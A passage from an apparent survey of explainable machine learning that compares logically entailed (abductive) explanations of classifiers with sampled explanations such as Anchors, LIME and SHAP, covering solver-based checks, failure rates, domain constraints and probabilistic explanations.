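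This explanation leaves out venom, although it is the only feature the reptile tree uses. With the other six features fixed, a non-venomous animal still scores highest as a reptile, at −0.0445 compared with −0.0537 for the next-best class. If the algorithm had tried to drop the tail before venom, it would have dropped the tail and kept venom. Both sets are minimal, and the entailment standard gives no reason to prefer either.

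The effect is easier to see in images. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* describes an algorithm that explained predictions on handwritten digits by removing pixels from the top left to the bottom right, so the pixels it kept were mostly in the bottom part of the image. These explanations were logically correct but gave little idea of why the network had recognised the digit. The paper suggests removing pixels far from the centre first, since the digit is usually in the middle.

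A different algorithm uses the counterexamples to find a smallest explanation. Each counterexample shows that at least one of the features it changes has to stay fixed. The algorithm collects these requirements, picks a smallest set of features that meets all of them and checks it with the solver. For the lender, it starts with nothing fixed, and the solver might return an applicant whose only change is a low income, which means income has to stay fixed. The next counterexample has high debt, no job and no citizenship, so at least one of those three features has to stay fixed too. "High income and low debt" meets both requirements and has no counterexample. No smaller set could meet both, so it is a smallest explanation.

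In the paper's tests on small neural networks, the smallest explanations were modestly smaller than those found by deletion, averaging 53% of the features compared with 58% on the nine datasets where both algorithms finished. On three other datasets, the search for the smallest explanations didn't finish within 30 minutes.

### Conflicting explanations

Two entailed explanations for different classes can never apply to the same input. If one entails approval and the other entails rejection, an input that matched both would have to get both decisions, but a classifier gives each input only one. The two explanations must therefore disagree about the value of at least one feature. For the lender, every abductive explanation of an approval includes high income and one of low debt, employment or citizenship. Every abductive explanation of a rejection is either "low income" or "high debt, unemployed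 and not a citizen". The first contradicts every approval explanation on income, and the second contradicts each one on debt, employment or citizenship.

Anchors have no such protection, as Ribeiro and colleagues concede. If a conflict did occur, they would want to alert the user, suggest further investigation and perhaps raise the precision threshold. A higher threshold does limit conflicts. Every input that matches two conflicting anchors is an exception to at least one of them, so if both anchors have a precision of at least τ under the same distribution,

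$$\Pr[\text{both anchors apply}] \le (1-\tau)\,\bigl(\mathrm{cov}(A) + \mathrm{cov}(B)\bigr)$$

For two anchors that each cover 10% of inputs, the overlap is at most 1% of inputs when τ = 0.95 and 0.2% when τ = 0.99. But any threshold below 1 allows some overlap, and the bound doesn't apply to inputs that the distribution never produces.

Checking for conflicts is much easier than checking entailment, because the test Siala and colleagues used needs only the two rules, not the classifier. Someone without access to the model can therefore still show that one of its explanations isn't entailed.

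The same idea applies to classifiers that are lists of rules. Siala and colleagues prove that if a rule applies to an input and never overlaps with a rule for another class, the features in the rule are sufficient for the prediction. A person could then read an explanation off the model. But rule-learning software rarely produces such models. In rule sets from the Orange library, about half of all pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped. For Boomer, which deliberately combines overlapping rules to improve accuracy, the figure was 99%.

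Decision trees avoid conflicts because each input follows only one path, but the paths often contain unnecessary conditions. Siala and colleagues found redundant conditions in 175 of 196 classification trees trained with scikit-learn. A condition was redundant if the cases it excluded reached the same class by other paths. About a third of all conditions in those trees were redundant. Finding a minimal explanation may therefore require a solver, even when people can follow the model by hand.

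### Is the guarantee worth longer explanations?

The main argument for entailment is the loan explanation that fits both approved and declined applications. Izza and colleagues conclude that unsound explanations are "hopeless whenever rigor is a key requirement" and that nobody should use them in high-risk settings. This is convincing for a rejected high earner, who learns nothing from hearing that the bank approved someone else because of a high income, but less convincing as a judgment of all rules with exceptions. If the bank approves 399 of every 400 high earners, people can learn a lot about how it decides from the explanation "high income", even though a high income doesn't guarantee approval.

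The main objection to worst-case entailment is that its explanations are long, and Izza and colleagues themselves mention the "often unwieldy size" of rigorous explanations. The congressional voting classifier has 506 PI-explanations across all its decisions, which include between nine and 13 of the 16 votes, most often ten. Shih and colleagues found 30 explanations for a single Republican's record. For the small neural networks in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, the deletion algorithm kept about 60% of the features on average, and for some inputs it couldn't drop any. On the digit images, it kept 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500.

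Some of this length comes from the classifier, not the standard. The abduction paper describes four neural networks trained on the congressional data and explains their predictions for the same Republican. These explanations have three to five votes, while the shortest for the earlier classifier has nine. If a classifier spreads its weight over many features, no short explanation can guarantee its prediction, and a long one correctly reflects that. But a person probably couldn't do much with a list of 500 pixels, even a correct one.

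### Which models can solvers handle?

Solvers can handle many types of model, but the model size they can manage varies a lot by type. The table shows average times from the early experiments. The times for the decision diagrams don't include compiling.

| Source | Classifier | Features | Task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shih and colleagues | compiled decision diagrams | 15–22 | find all PI-explanations of one prediction | 0.02 s |
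| *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* | neural networks with 10–20 hidden neurons | 9–32 | find one abductive explanation | 0.06–0.85 s |
| *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* | neural networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons, telling two digits apart | 784 | find one abductive explanation | 53 s |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | boosted trees, 50 per class, up to three questions deep | 9–21 | repair one anchor | 0.12–8.26 s |

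These results date from 2018 and 2019, so they don't show the current limit. The boosted trees were large enough to be useful, since adding more or deeper trees didn't improve accuracy much on those datasets. In 2020, Ignatiev judged that the approach could handle boosted trees of practical size but only neural networks of "modest size".

Siala and colleagues (2025) used a SAT solver to look for every conflict and redundancy in 736 rule-based models (trees and rule sets), with a limit of one hour per model. The models averaged 17 to 175 rules, depending on the software, and only 57 searches ran out of time. Each search can take thousands of solver calls, far more than one explanation needs, so explaining a single prediction should be easily feasible for such models. For larger neural networks, researchers often check only the completions within a set distance of the input.

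## How often do sampled explanations fail the worst-case test?

Researchers can measure how often sampled explanations have counterexamples by generating anchors and having a solver check each one against the whole feature space. The first such tests, in 2019, used small models trained on tabular data. On four of the first five datasets, more than 80% of anchors had a counterexample, and on the fifth only 3% did. Newer tests on other kinds of model have also found high failure rates.

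### Checking anchors with a solver

Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees, 50 per class, on the three datasets from the 2018 Anchors paper and two others, *compas* and *german*. *Compas* is used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and *german* to classify people as good or bad credit risks. The researchers generated an anchor for every distinct row and checked each one with a solver.

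The researchers first validate the anchor with a single solver call that looks for a counterexample. If the solver finds one, they repair the anchor by running the deletion algorithm with the anchor's features last in the order. If it finds none, they refine the anchor by running the deletion algorithm on the anchor's own features, which removes any that aren't needed.

For the lender, "high income" fails validation, and the repair starts with all four features fixed. It can free debt and then employment, because citizenship is still fixed. Freeing citizenship too would allow the counterexample, so the repaired explanation is "high income and citizen". The explanation "high income, low debt and employed" passes validation, and refinement shortens it to "high income and employed".

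The researchers did the same for LIME, and Ignatiev later added results for SHAP, which uses a method from game theory to divide a prediction's score among the features. The table gives the percentage of explanations that had a counterexample.

| Dataset | Rows explained | Anchors | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0 | 24.0 | 17.0 |
| rcdv | 3,696 | 99.4 | 94.1 | 85.9 |
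| compas | 778 | 84.4 | 71.9 | 60.4 |
| german | 1,000 | 99.7 | 85.3 | 63.0 |

LIME seems to do better than Anchors on every dataset except *lending*, but it had help. LIME needs to know how many features to return, and the researchers gave it the size of a sufficient explanation that they had already computed. Its explanations were therefore long enough to be sufficient, and they failed because they contained the wrong features. Anchors had to choose its own length, and it often chose one that was too short:

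| Dataset | Features in dataset | Average anchor | After repair or refinement | Smallest sufficient explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| rcdv | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| compas | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| german | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

On *german*, no sufficient explanation had fewer than three features, so every anchor with one or two necessarily failed. On *rcdv*, the minimum was four, and the average anchor had 3.3. On *lending*, one or two features usually determine a tree's prediction, so a short rule can be sufficient. The 3% failure rate there is probably due more to those trees than to Anchors. Anchors rarely included unnecessary features, and refinement could shorten at most 1.7% of them on any dataset.

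Checking an anchor was fast for models of this size, taking between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, compared with 0.10 to 0.39 seconds to generate it. Finding a smallest sufficient explanation from scratch took longer, about a minute per row on *german*.

### The pit viper and the toad

The small animal classifier's anchor for the pit viper, "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins", fails because the toad is a counterexample. The toad is a real animal and appears in the dataset. The classifier scores it higher as an amphibian (0.0079, because it has no tail) than as a reptile (−0.0445, because it isn't venomous). Ignatiev mentions many similar counterexamples.

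The rule fixes the answers to only two of the classifier's seven questions, the ones about milk and fins. The prediction stays "reptile" only if the animal has a backbone, has no feathers, doesn't have six legs, and has a tail, venom or both. Three of the 32 combinations of answers to the other five questions meet these conditions, so the rule's precision is about 9% if all combinations are equally likely.

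Many of the other 29 combinations describe animals that don't exist, such as one with feathers and six legs. A sampler that starts from real rows would produce fewer of these and could give the same rule a much higher precision.

### Larger and newer tests

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, repeated the solver check on a larger scale. They divided the numerical features of 24 public datasets into four, five or six ranges, which gave 62 versions. They trained a decision list (a series of if-then rules tried in order), boosted trees and a small neural network on each version. On average, 24% of anchors were sufficient for the decision lists, 14% for the boosted trees and 7% for the networks. When the solver excluded completions that broke rules found in the training data, these figures rose to between 70% and 74%, so the share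 of sufficient anchors depends heavily on whether unrealistic counterexamples count.

SHAP did better in this test, with 49% to 73% of its explanations sufficient before the solver ignored any completions. But the researchers counted every feature with a weight in favour of the prediction as part of the explanation. This can produce long explanations, which pass more easily because they fix more features. Most of the sufficient explanations from all three methods included unnecessary features.

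Much of this evidence comes from a small circle of researchers who develop solver-based explanations as an alternative to Anchors. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva worked on both the 2019 and the 2022 tests. A different group, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), also presented a solver-based method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, and tested Anchors on neural networks that classify images. They checked explanations for 100 images per dataset, and only within a set distance of each image. Even within that distance, just 25% of anchors were sufficient for handwritten digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for small photographs. For sufficient input subsets, the masking method, the figures were 22%, 6% and 0%.

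Entailment is stricter, so the pass rates under it can't be higher. But tools for checking neural networks often use approximate bounds, which can fail to prove that a sufficient explanation is sufficient, so the measured rates may be slightly too low. To produce an explanation with a proof, the new method took two minutes for digits and almost three hours for traffic signs, while Anchors took about a second or less per image.

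In 2025, Siala and colleagues found conflicting anchors most often for logistic regression on *lending*, the dataset on which anchors for boosted trees had done well. This suggests that the good result may not carry over to other classifiers. The 2025 tests used different models and checks from the 2019 experiment, so they support its general finding but not its exact percentages.

### Counting the exceptions

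Validation gives the same result for an anchor with a single exception as for one that is wrong half the time. To distinguish these cases, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured how many completions kept the prediction in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They used binarised neural networks, in which the weights and the signals between layers are all either −1 or 1. Such networks can be translated exactly into Boolean formulas. Their networks had only about 25 neurons per layer, but the formulas still had between 21,000 and 75,000 variables.

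A SAT solver looks for one solution to a formula, while a model counter counts all the solutions. ("Model" here is the logician's word for a solution, not a machine-learning model.) The researchers used a model counter to find what fraction of the completions matching the anchor kept the prediction. For the lender's rule "high income", this fraction would be 7/8.

Exact counting was too slow even for these networks, so they estimated the count with a program called ApproxMC3. It adds random conditions to the formula, each removing about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to count. For example, if 40 solutions remain after eight conditions, the original formula had about 40 × 2⁸ = 10,240.

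The researchers generated anchors for 300 randomly chosen test rows from each of *adult*, *lending* and *rcdv*, with τ = 0.95. Anchors' precision estimates averaged about 0.99 on all three datasets. The counted precision was lower by an average of 0.13 on *lending*, 0.25 on *rcdv* and 0.34 on *adult*, where about a third of the completions got a different prediction.

They then counted only completions that differed from the original row in at most half of the free features. The average gap fell to 0.08 on *lending*, 0.21 on *rcdv* and 0.20 on *adult*. Half is a loose limit on closeness, since with ten free yes-or-no features it would still include 638 of the 1,024 completions. Anchors might do better in a smaller neighbourhood, but the experiment didn't test one.

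The counter's own errors probably don't explain the larger gaps. Formally, it guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, with 80% confidence. But the researchers cite earlier tests in which the actual error was about 4%, and they saw similar accuracy in their own trials.

The choice of distribution is a more serious problem for the comparison. The count treats every completion as equally likely, while Anchors samples real rows and overwrites some of their values. For the lender's rule "high income", switching from the population's distribution to a uniform one lowers precision by about 0.12. This drop nearly equals the average gap on *lending*, even though both precisions are exact.

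### Giving Anchors uniform samples

Izza and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer. They trained decision trees up to 16 questions deep on seven datasets and explained up to 500 rows from each. They ran Anchors twice with its default threshold of 0.95, first with the training data and then with uniformly sampled rows. Both times, they calculated the precision of the anchors under the uniform distribution. They didn't need an approximate counter, because with a decision tree they could add up the completions on each path.

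| Dataset | Precision (%), training data | Precision (%), uniform samples | Anchor length, training data | Anchor length, uniform samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 76.8 | 93.7 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| dermatology | 32.9 | 87.2 | 4.8 | 13.1 |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 69.4 | 97.3 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| letter | 71.3 | 66.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| soybean | 33.6 | 75.0 | 8.6 | 19.2 |
| spambase | 63.3 | 65.3 | 6.3 | 28.0 |
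| texture | 32.2 | 31.6 | 16.5 | 17.5 |

On four datasets, uniform samples raised average precision by 17 to 54 percentage points. The trees and the way of measuring precision stayed the same, so the change in samples must have caused the improvement. Higher precision usually required longer rules, although the chess anchors became both shorter and more precise.

The results on the other three datasets are harder to explain. Precision either hardly changed or fell, and only the chess anchors averaged above 95%. Sampling chance can't account for averages this low. If a rule's true precision under D were 0.65, it would match 59 samples in a row less than once in ten billion attempts.

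Anchors may still not have been sampling uniformly. Izza and colleagues point out that the software can generate samples from outside the distribution of the data it receives. Or the search may have found no rule above the threshold and returned its best attempt, as some versions of the software do. Anchors' own precision estimates would help to distinguish these cases, but the published results don't include them. The trees did allow short, precise explanations. On *texture*, the researchers' own method averaged 5.4 features with 99.4% precision, while more than 80% of the features in the anchors weren't on the path the tree had followed for the row being explained.

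*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) reports a simpler failure of the software, in which the class in an anchor sometimes differs from the class the model predicted for the input. The paper attributes poor precision on several datasets, including ones about credit approval and diabetes, to this mismatch. Such a rule doesn't explain the prediction, however many samples support it.

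### Do these results show that anchors break their guarantee?

An anchor can do badly in these experiments because it has exceptions that its threshold allows, because the researchers measured its precision under a different distribution, or because the software's estimate of its precision was wrong.

An anchor can fail in the solver experiment because of exceptions that its own precision threshold allows. An average anchor on *german* leaves about 19 features free. Even if each had only two possible values, they would have 524,288 completions. With τ = 0.95 and a uniform distribution, 26,214 of these could get a different prediction without breaking the guarantee, but just one would make the anchor fail validation. The experiment therefore shows how rarely anchors meet the entailment standard, but not how often they fall below their own threshold. On *rcdv*, 99.4% of anchors for boosted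 trees had a counterexample, but in the 2018 Anchors paper, which used different boosted trees on the same dataset, anchors were right for 94.8% of the real test rows they applied to.

Rare exceptions can't explain the gaps in the counting experiment, because one exception among thousands of completions hardly changes the precision. The gaps must come from the change of distribution, wrong estimates or both, and the experiment can't separate the two. The decision-tree experiment isolates the effect of the distribution on the four datasets where uniform samples helped. Precision stayed low on the other datasets, which may point to wrong estimates, but no experiment isolates their effect.

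A test of the guarantee would have to use D, the distribution that Anchors sampled from. Researchers could take the anchors that the software reported as meeting τ, draw many new samples from D for each, and check whether more than a share α of the anchors had precision below τ. This would need only the sampler and the ability to run the classifier. None of the three experiments did this, so none shows that anchors break their guarantee.

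Some critics think the guarantee should have been stricter. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) quotes the 2018 paper's description of an anchor, under which "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". The critics argue that if this is true, an anchor should qualify as an abductive explanation, and they present the 2019 failure rates as the share of anchors that are incorrect.

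This is a fair reading of that sentence, and someone who sees only the rule may well read it the same way. But the formal definition in the 2018 paper allows exceptions, and in the 2016 workshop paper Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that they expected precision to be close to 95%. Shih and colleagues, who proposed the strict standard, also described anchors as a probabilistic extension of their own explanations, because an anchor makes the same decision highly likely while their explanations guarantee it. Ignatiev acknowledges that the negative results assume an explanation must hold over the entire feature space. The criticism therefore applies to the 2018 paper's description of anchors in words, and to anyone who uses an anchor as if it had no exceptions.

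## Should a counterexample count if no real input looks like it?

If a medical classifier has yes-or-no features for "male" and "pregnant", its feature space contains pregnant men. Data preparation creates more impossible inputs. Software often splits an age feature with seven groups into seven yes-or-no features, one per group. Those seven features have 128 combinations, but only seven describe a possible patient, because everybody belongs to exactly one age group.

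An input is off-manifold if real data would never or almost never contain it. Under the entailment standard, an explanation can exclude an off-manifold counterexample only by fixing more features. Yu and colleagues, who ran the 2022 solver tests on anchors, object that this makes explanations longer than they need to be. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) describes a decision tree that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. A few pixels might be enough to determine the tree's answer for every image of either digit. But if the other pixels could show part of a cat, the tree might change its answer, so the explanation would have to fix more pixels to exclude an image that nobody will submit.

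### Why an impossible input might still matter

Defenders of entailment can answer that an explanation describes the classifier, not the world. Marques-Silva calls logic-based explanations "model-precise", and a classifier assigns a class to every point in feature space. The lender's rule rejects an unemployed high earner with high debt and no citizenship whether or not such a person exists. If we ignore that rejection, we can't tell the lender's rule from one that approves every high earner.

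People can also be wrong about which inputs are impossible. Someone without a job can have a high income from investments, for example. Other odd inputs come from mistakes, such as a clerk ticking the wrong box or a form recording an unanswered question as "no". This argument is fairly strong for a loan form but much weaker for digits combined with cats, at least if nobody is trying to fool the classifier.

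Some counterexamples are ordinary data, like the toad that refuted the pit viper's anchor. Weinbauer and colleagues found many in datasets whose inputs, unlike table rows, vary in size. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, 14% of the molecules occur inside another molecule with the opposite label. For these, even the whole molecule isn't a sufficient explanation, and a test of realism wouldn't exclude the counterexample, because both molecules are real. In the protein dataset ENZYMES, only 2.2% of the proteins have this problem, but removing it would require relabelling 82% of the dataset, presumably because a few small structures occur inside many larger ones.

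### Testing only the possible inputs

The usual remedy is to keep the entailment standard but test only inputs that satisfy a set of domain constraints. If C(z) means that input z satisfies all of them, S is sufficient when

$$\forall z \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \left( C(z) \;\wedge\; z_S = x_S \right) \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x)$$

Constraints can't make a sufficient set insufficient. If S has no counterexample anywhere in feature space, it has none among the possible inputs, which are a subset of that space. Some features in S may be unnecessary under the constraints, and the deletion algorithm can remove them. Every abductive explanation therefore contains a minimal explanation under the constraints, so the shortest explanation never gets longer. Gorji and Rubin (2021) proved this for yes-or-no features in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, and Yu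 and colleagues extended it to any classifier that a solver can reason about.

In one of Gorji and Rubin's examples, a company's classifier decides which graduates to interview based on four courses. It invites a graduate who took Probability and Artificial Intelligence but not Logic. If the explanation has to hold over the whole feature space, it must include all three facts. But students can't take Artificial Intelligence without Probability, so under that constraint the explanation can leave Probability out.

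We must exclude impossible inputs from the test. If we have the classifier reject them instead, they become counterexamples to every explanation for approval that they match. For example, if we assume that every high earner has a job, "high income" is enough to explain our applicant's approval when we exclude unemployed high earners, but the shortest explanation becomes "high income and employed" when we treat them as rejected.

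Gorji and Rubin show how large this difference can be with a decision tree trained to predict recovery from head injuries, using data on 6,945 patients. For one patient, the explanation over the whole feature space had four conditions, including "not in age group 6" and "not in age group 7". Because each patient belongs to exactly one age group, "in age group 1" could replace both, leaving three conditions. Treating impossible patients as negative cases instead lengthened the explanation, which then had to fix all 25 yes-or-no features created by splitting age and the other multi-valued features.

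Yu and colleagues extracted constraints automatically. They ignored the class column and treated each feature in turn as the target. A solver then searched for short if-then rules that had no exceptions in the training data, such as "if the relationship is 'husband', the person is married". It found about 2,000 rules per dataset. The table shows the average number of features in the smallest explanation, without and with these rules, for four of the datasets.

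| Dataset | Decision list | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 7.5 → 3.7 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 7.5 → 3.0 |
| compas | 5.7 → 3.7 | 3.9 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 2.8 |
| lending | 5.3 → 4.3 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 4.4 → 2.5 |
| recidivism | 9.5 → 5.6 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 4.0 |

The reductions cost almost nothing in computing time. For neural networks, the average time per explanation even fell, from 0.20 to 0.15 seconds.

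In the solver tests, these rules raised the share of sufficient explanations to above 70% for Anchors and to between 92% and 95% for SHAP, but to only 31% to 61% for LIME, depending on the classifier. Most of the measured failures of Anchors and SHAP, but not all, therefore came from impossible inputs. Some of the remaining counterexamples may be unrealistic in ways that the rules don't capture.

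### Explanations that depend on the constraint

A constraint can shorten an explanation without improving it, since the explanation may then be sufficient because of the constraint rather than the classifier. Suppose again that every high earner has a job. Everyone without a job then has a low income, and the lender rejects everyone with a low income, so "unemployed" is a sufficient explanation for a rejection. Without the constraint, the explanation would also have to include high debt and no citizenship. The short version is true of every possible applicant, but it wrongly suggests that finding a job would help, when the lender would still reject an applicant who found a badly paid one.

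Yu and colleagues give a stranger example, in which a classifier outputs 1 if at least two of three features are on. The input has the first two on and the third off. If a constraint guarantees that the first two are on whenever the third is off, then "the third feature is off" is sufficient for the output 1, even though turning a feature off can never change this classifier's output from 0 to 1.

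Constraints can also increase the number of explanations. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to predict whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe. For one board, the prediction had 8 explanations over the whole feature space, 11 after they ruled out squares containing both an X and an O, and 46 after they also required the players to have taken turns. One of the 46 consists of three empty squares and an O in a fourth. In a finished game, this means that X has won, because O can't have completed a line and the board isn't full. But that conclusion depends on the rules of the game, and the explanation doesn't include any squares with an X.

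*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* gives an extreme example of this problem. A classifier reads only its last feature, and a constraint requires this feature to be on exactly when at least half of the others are. With 21 features, all on, any ten of the first 20 form a minimal explanation. There are 184,756 such sets, and none includes the feature that the classifier reads.

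The paper's remedy uses coverage, which here means the set of possible inputs an explanation applies to. It discards a sufficient explanation if another one applies to all the same inputs and more. For the lender's rejections, "low income" covers eight possible applicants and "unemployed" covers four of those eight, so only "low income" remains. In the example with 21 features, only the last feature remains.

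This test takes a lot of computation because it has to rule out every broader explanation, and each of those needs its own check against all possible inputs. The paper proves that the problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than the problems SAT solvers handle. The test can also favour longer explanations. For the head-injury patient, "not in age group 6 or 7" covers more people than "in age group 1", so the explanation with four conditions would replace the one with three. Gorji and Rubin chose to keep both explanations.

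When two features always agree among the possible inputs, swapping one for the other in an explanation doesn't change which inputs it applies to, even if the classifier uses only one of them. Coverage therefore can't help us choose between the two explanations. The paper suggests keeping one explanation from each such group, but the definition doesn't ensure that this one includes the feature the classifier uses. To find out which feature that is, we would have to run the classifier on inputs where the two differ, but the constraint excludes those inputs.

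### Who decides what is possible?

Some constraints on which inputs are possible are certain because they follow from how software encodes the data or from the rules of a game. Others are claims about the world, and a mistaken one can exclude a real person's data from the test.

Rules mined from data can exclude real inputs. Yu and colleagues tested their rules on held-out rows and found an average accuracy above 99%. But if 1% of new rows broke each of 2,000 rules, the average new row would break 20. The violations probably cluster in a small group of unusual rows, but the solver would still exclude those real rows as impossible.

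Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee such rules for unseen inputs, and one of their own examples shows the danger. In a six-row extract from *adult*, all the rows fit the rule that a man recorded as "not in family" is separated. With this rule, an explanation for a prediction of low income can leave out marital status. But a married man who lives apart from his wife might also be recorded as "not in family". The classifier in the example predicts a high income for anyone who is married, so he is a counterexample that the rule excludes.

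One algorithm lists the rules that an explanation depends on. It removes one rule at a time, uses a solver to check whether the explanation still holds, and keeps the rule on the list if it doesn't. A reader can then see that the explanation "male and not in family" depends on a rule about separated men, and can reject the explanation if the rule seems wrong.

A short list of rules can't describe what a handwritten digit looks like, so for images, researchers often train an out-of-distribution detector, a second model that classifies whether an input resembles real data. In the definition above, C(z) then means that the detector accepts z. Amir and colleagues point out that detecting out-of-distribution inputs is often harder than the original classification task. A small decision tree may be enough to tell 0s from 1s, but telling digits from all other images may take a large neural network.

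They also prove that the detector makes explanations harder to compute. Under mild assumptions about the types of model, finding an explanation with a detector is at least as hard as finding the same kind of explanation for the detector itself. Suppose, for example, that a trivial classifier gives one class to the input being explained and another to everything else. Any other completion that the detector accepts is then a counterexample, so to check an explanation we have to prove that the detector rejects every completion except the original input.

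An algorithm can find a subset-minimal explanation for a decision tree alone in time polynomial in the tree's size. Adding a neural network as the detector makes the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. For a linear classifier, adding a detector moves the problem of finding a smallest explanation from polynomial time to a class above NP. A detector of the same type as the model doesn't make the problem fundamentally harder for trees or neural networks, but it does for linear classifiers, unless P equals NP. These are worst-case results, and particular models may be much easier to explain, but a lender that chose a simple model because it is easy to explain could lose that advantage by adding a detector.

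The detector can also be wrong, and Amir and colleagues describe the inputs it accepts as an approximation of the intended ones. In particular, it may reject real inputs because they are rare. In the population where 99% of high earners have jobs, the lender's counterexample matches one high earner in 400. A detector that treats anything that rare as unrealistic would let "high income" pass the test, even though the lender rejects those people.

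### Counting only recorded rows

The crudest way to decide which inputs are possible is to count only recorded ones, such as the lender's past applications. This is equivalent to a constraint that forbids every unrecorded input. The check takes a single pass through the data and works for any classifier, since it needs only the predictions. For 10,000 applications with 20 features each, it takes at most 200,000 comparisons.

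A short explanation checked only against a dataset can easily pass because nobody has recorded its counterexample. Most possible inputs aren't in the data. With 20 yes-or-no features, 10,000 rows cover at most 1% of feature space. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* gives the example of explaining that a mouse is a mammal because it gives milk, and that an eagle isn't one because it lays eggs. Both explanations can pass if the dataset has no platypus, which gives milk and lays eggs.

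*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* proves that this problem has no complete solution. Its list of desirable properties, or axioms, includes three that most people would want:

- Success: every input in the dataset gets at least one explanation.
- Coherence: explanations for different classes never apply to the same input, recorded or not.
- Irreducibility: no feature in an explanation is unnecessary for passing the test on the dataset.

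No method that builds explanations from an input's own feature values can satisfy all three on every dataset. The proof needs only three rows and two features:

| Row | Feature A | Feature B | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | on | 0 |
| 2 | on | off | 1 |
| 3 | off | off | 2 |

For row 1, "A is off" isn't sufficient, because row 3 also has A off and belongs to another class. "B is on" is sufficient without A, because no other row has B on. The method must therefore return "B is on" to satisfy success and irreducibility. Likewise, the only possible explanation for row 2 is "A is on". An input with both features on matches both explanations, which breaks coherence. Explanations that hold over the whole feature space can't conflict like this.

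The paper proves four other conflicts of this kind. One is that a method can't always return irreducible explanations and also guarantee that they stay valid as the dataset grows. On the lender's records, "high income" could remain a valid explanation for years, until the first unemployed high earner with high debt and no citizenship applied.

The paper recommends giving up irreducibility, arguing that laws may entitle people to an explanation and that contradictory explanations are mistaken. This can make explanations much longer. In a dataset of 101 zoo animals, "gives milk" is enough to explain why an antelope is a mammal, and "has feathers" is enough to explain why a crow is a bird. No animal in the dataset has both features, but both explanations could apply to one that did. The paper's strictest coherent method keeps only explanations that can't conflict with any other. One such explanation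 for the antelope uses 14 of the 16 features, and none of the 14 can be removed.

The alternative is to train a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on every recorded animal, and then explain the tree over the whole feature space. The antelope's explanation is again "gives milk", and the crow's becomes "has feathers and doesn't give milk", so the two can't conflict. But the tree and the classifier may disagree on animals outside the dataset, so the explanations, which are proven for the tree everywhere, are proven for the classifier only on the 101 animals in the data.

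## What changes if an explanation need only hold with a stated probability?

Domain constraints shorten explanations by removing impossible completions from the test. A probabilistic explanation can also be shorter because it keeps every completion but allows a stated share of them to fail. It has to meet the same precision standard as an anchor, but its precision comes from an exact calculation or a proven lower bound, not from samples, so two people who use the same classifier and distribution get the same answer.

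Wäldchen and colleagues, who called these sets relevant sets, point out that sampling is often good enough. It fails only when the true precision is very close to τ. A few hundred samples are enough to distinguish a precision of 0.99 from one of 0.90, but not 0.951 from 0.949. An exact calculation settles these close cases. It also makes clear which distribution the result refers to, which has been a problem with the Anchors software.

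The main motive is still shorter explanations. In support, Koriche and colleagues cite classic psychology studies in which people could hold about seven separate items in short-term memory but reason about only four or five interacting variables. This argument is plausible but indirect, since those studies weren't about classifiers and someone with a written explanation doesn't need to memorise it. Koriche and colleagues also cite user studies of AI explanations that favour short ones.

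### Computing precision exactly

Izza and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a small decision tree. It has three features, with four, four and two possible values, so the feature space has 32 points. For the input (4, 4, 2), fixing features 1 and 3 leaves four completions, and the tree gives them all the same prediction. Neither feature can be dropped without losing this guarantee, so the pair is an abductive explanation.

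Fixing only feature 3 leaves 16 completions, each of which follows exactly one path through the tree. Three paths to the original prediction cover 3, 3 and 9 completions, and one path to the other class covers the remaining one. Precision is therefore 15/16, or 0.9375. At τ = 0.93, feature 3 is enough by itself, while entailment needs two features. Listing the completions is unnecessary in a larger tree, because the number on each path is the product of the number of values that each free feature can take there.

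Other classifiers need different counting methods. A naive Bayes classifier adds up a weight for each feature value and predicts the class with the higher total. Izza and colleagues round the weights to whole numbers and then count, one feature at a time, how many completions reach each total. In their example, the classifier predicts that a listener is young from whether they like each of five radio stations. The abductive explanation contains stations 1, 2 and 5. With τ = 0.85, the deletion algorithm first checks station 1 and keeps it, because freeing it would lower precision to 6/8. It then frees station 2, which leaves precision at 7/8. Freeing station 5 as well would lower precision to 9/16, so the final explanation is that the listener likes stations 1 and 5.

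### How much shorter do explanations get?

Izza and colleagues searched for the smallest explanations of decision trees on seven datasets, treating all completions as equally likely. Anchors had mostly fallen short of their threshold on these same trees. The table gives the average number of features per explanation. With τ = 1 under this uniform distribution, the standard is the same as entailment.

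| Dataset | τ = 1 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| dermatology | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| letter | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| soybean | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
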